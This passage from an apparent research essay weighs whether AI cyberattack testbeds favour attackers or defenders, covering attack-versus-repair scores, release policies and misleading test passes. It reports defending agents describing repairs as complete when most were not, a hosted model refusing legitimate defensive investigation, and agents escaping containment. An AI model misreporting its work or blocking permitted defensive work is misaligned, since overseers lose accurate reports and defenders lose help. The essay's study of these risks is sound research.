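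The plan for keeping the agents contained is less convincing. Zhuo and colleagues themselves point out that cyber ranges are well suited to training attackers, so attackers would have good reason to steal from an audited range. AI companies have accidentally let agents escape, despite having far more money than most ranges. The "defensive-only" agents might not stay defensive either, since Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers can cheaply retrain a model to undo its safety training.

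The best reply comes from Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, even if defenders benefit eventually. One reason is that a released harness gets more powerful whenever somebody connects it to a better model. Cochise, an attack harness that Happe and Cito built, reportedly became 16 to 25 times more successful with models released from around November 2025. They couldn't have tested for that when they released Cochise, and they can't take it back.

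The other reason is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool used on billions of devices, received so many bad AI-written security reports that the valid share fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025. They stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The reports later improved, but handling the good ones then took hours a day. But defenders with enough staff can evidently benefit a great deal. Happe and colleagues also cite Mozilla, which reported 423 security fixes in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with about 21 a month in 2025.

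Researchers have also done little to protect outsiders from their attack tools. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 54 papers that introduced autonomous attacking agents. Of these, 91% described precautions for the experiment and 57% mentioned dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. The audit left out benchmarks and counted only what the papers reported, so testbed builders may do better.

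The two sides disagree less about a closed testbed than about the wider race between attackers and defenders. Happe and colleagues accept that good defence requires understanding attackers, and they recommend keeping attack components behind controlled access. Zhuo and colleagues want to keep those components inside audited cyber ranges. Neither position supports publicly releasing a strong trained attacker.

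The main disagreement is over whether defenders can act on a testbed's findings before attackers do. A testbed for interdependent attacks has an advantage here because many of its findings would concern how a company connects its agents, which the company can change itself. The wholesaler, for example, could immediately stop its email assistant from editing account numbers, without waiting for anyone to patch the software or improve the model.

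### Attack and repair compared

Heldt and colleagues tried to measure whether AI agents are better at attacking software or at repairing it. They built five private software environments. Four contained flaws they had investigated, some still unpatched, and the fifth was a protocol they had constructed. An attacking agent had to submit a working exploit, and a defending agent a repair that kept the program working. Programs, not language models, scored each attempt from 0 to 1. The table averages the scores across seven combinations of model and harness.

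| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair did better than attack in two environments and worse in three. In two other environments, which consisted of cryptographic challenges, repair did better by 0.596 and 0.204.

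Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. The older GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, 175 compared with 161, though that difference could be due to chance. Results also varied with the type of flaw. In 20 cases where a program used memory it had already released, Opus 4.7 exploited every flaw but repaired only 11.

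An overall average would hide most of this. The five private environments average −0.164, which looks like an advantage for attackers. Adding the two cryptographic ones with equal weight brings the average to −0.003, almost zero. Heldt and colleagues rightly keep the two collections apart because their scores aren't comparable, but combining them shows how easily the choice of tasks could decide the answer. A company needs to know about the flaws in its own software, which it can't learn from an average over other people's software.

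The difference between a model's attack and repair scores can also be misleading. On the private environments, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average repair score, 0.217, but Opus 5 scored 0.600 as an attacker and Gemini only 0.044. Gemini seems to favour defence only because it attacks worse, so a defender would gain nothing by choosing it over Opus 5.

Even reliable scores for each role wouldn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The attack and repair tasks have different criteria, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equal ability. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well rather than a random sample. And a good repair protects nobody until people install it, while an attacker can use an exploit immediately.

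### What to release

A testbed's builders can further shift the balance toward defenders by choosing what to release and to whom. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined, 39% released their code. Only 7% reported withholding code or restricting access to it for security reasons, and 43% didn't mention whether it was available.

Publishing everything makes a study easiest to reproduce, because anyone can rerun the experiment and check the original transcripts. But it provides no protection against misuse, and nobody can reverse it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the security company ThreatBook discontinued the tool after attackers abused it, but independent copies are still available.

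One compromise is to publish the code without the attack records. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in mobile apps, includes its harness, 13 app environments and 495 automatic checks. It withholds the agents' exploits and run logs, as well as examples of newly found flaws that didn't yet have a public fix. Other researchers can rerun the test, but they can't check how the original agents got their results. Attackers don't get working exploits, though they can still use the environments and checks to train or practise. *CyberDualEval* adds terms that limit its use to lawful research, but criminals can ignore them.

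With hosted access, researchers use a testbed that stays on its owner's machines. Hack The Box kept control of the practice machines that Heckel rented, but the attacking agents ran on Heckel's side, so this didn't restrict them. A safer version would host the agents too, so that the owner could watch for misuse and close accounts. But outsiders couldn't inspect every part of the testbed or repeat the experiment after the service shut down.

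Safeguards on hosted models can also block defenders. Happe and colleagues recount that Hugging Face wanted to use Claude Opus to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents. The model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open model instead.

The last option is to give full access only to researchers the builders have vetted. Heldt and colleagues published their anonymised results and analysis scripts, so anyone can recalculate their tables. They withheld the private code, exploits, repairs and transcripts, and invited researchers to apply for access. This protects users of the unpatched software and helps keep the tasks out of training data. But most readers have to trust that the experiments happened as described, and the people deciding who gets access may be unfair or turn away their critics.

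Builders can publish some parts of a testbed and restrict others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of attacks that get round a model's safeguards, proposes asking whether a release only documents a weakness or makes it much easier to exploit. By that standard, the wholesaler's rules, workload and overall results could probably be public. The trained attacker and any transcript that reveals an unpatched flaw should go only to vetted researchers. The emulated network and its automatic scoring are the hardest parts to decide on, because other researchers need them to check the results, but an attacker could train on them. Hosting them for remote use, without releasing copies, seems a reasonable compromise.

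### When passing a test makes things worse

A testbed that gives attackers nothing can still help them by persuading a company to deploy an unsafe system. Suppose half of the email assistants on the market are secure, and a test passes all of the secure ones and 80% of the others. Of every 100 assistants, 90 pass, and only 50 of those are secure, so a pass raises the chance that an assistant is secure from 50% to about 56%. If the wholesaler takes the pass as proof and stops having a clerk check changes to bank details, it may be worse off than if it had never run the test.

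*Trident* shows how this could happen. Its defenders had trained only against attackers that followed fixed rules, and had learned to rely on those attackers' habits. The usual test couldn't reveal this weakness because it used the same kind of attacker, but an attacker that behaved differently exposed it.

Repairs can also look better than they are. Heldt and colleagues found that at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of the 524 periods in which a defending agent's software had stopped the original one. Some of this software was unfinished, so the rate for final repairs could be lower. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. Nine of the 12 private-environment repairs that agents described as complete received less than full marks.

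In a separate experiment, the attacker could read each repair and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but this doesn't prove that repairs rarely survive an adaptive attacker, because a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the repair broke the program. Heldt and colleagues checked only five rounds in detail, so they can't say how many of the 115 were real break-ins.

A more realistic testbed would catch more of these failures, but it might also make the ones it misses more dangerous, because people would trust its results more. Its builders should therefore publish the limits of each test along with the score, including whether the attackers could adapt and which permissions the agents had. If the wholesaler's assistant passed a test in which it could only read supplier records, the company would have learned very little about whether to let the assistant change them.
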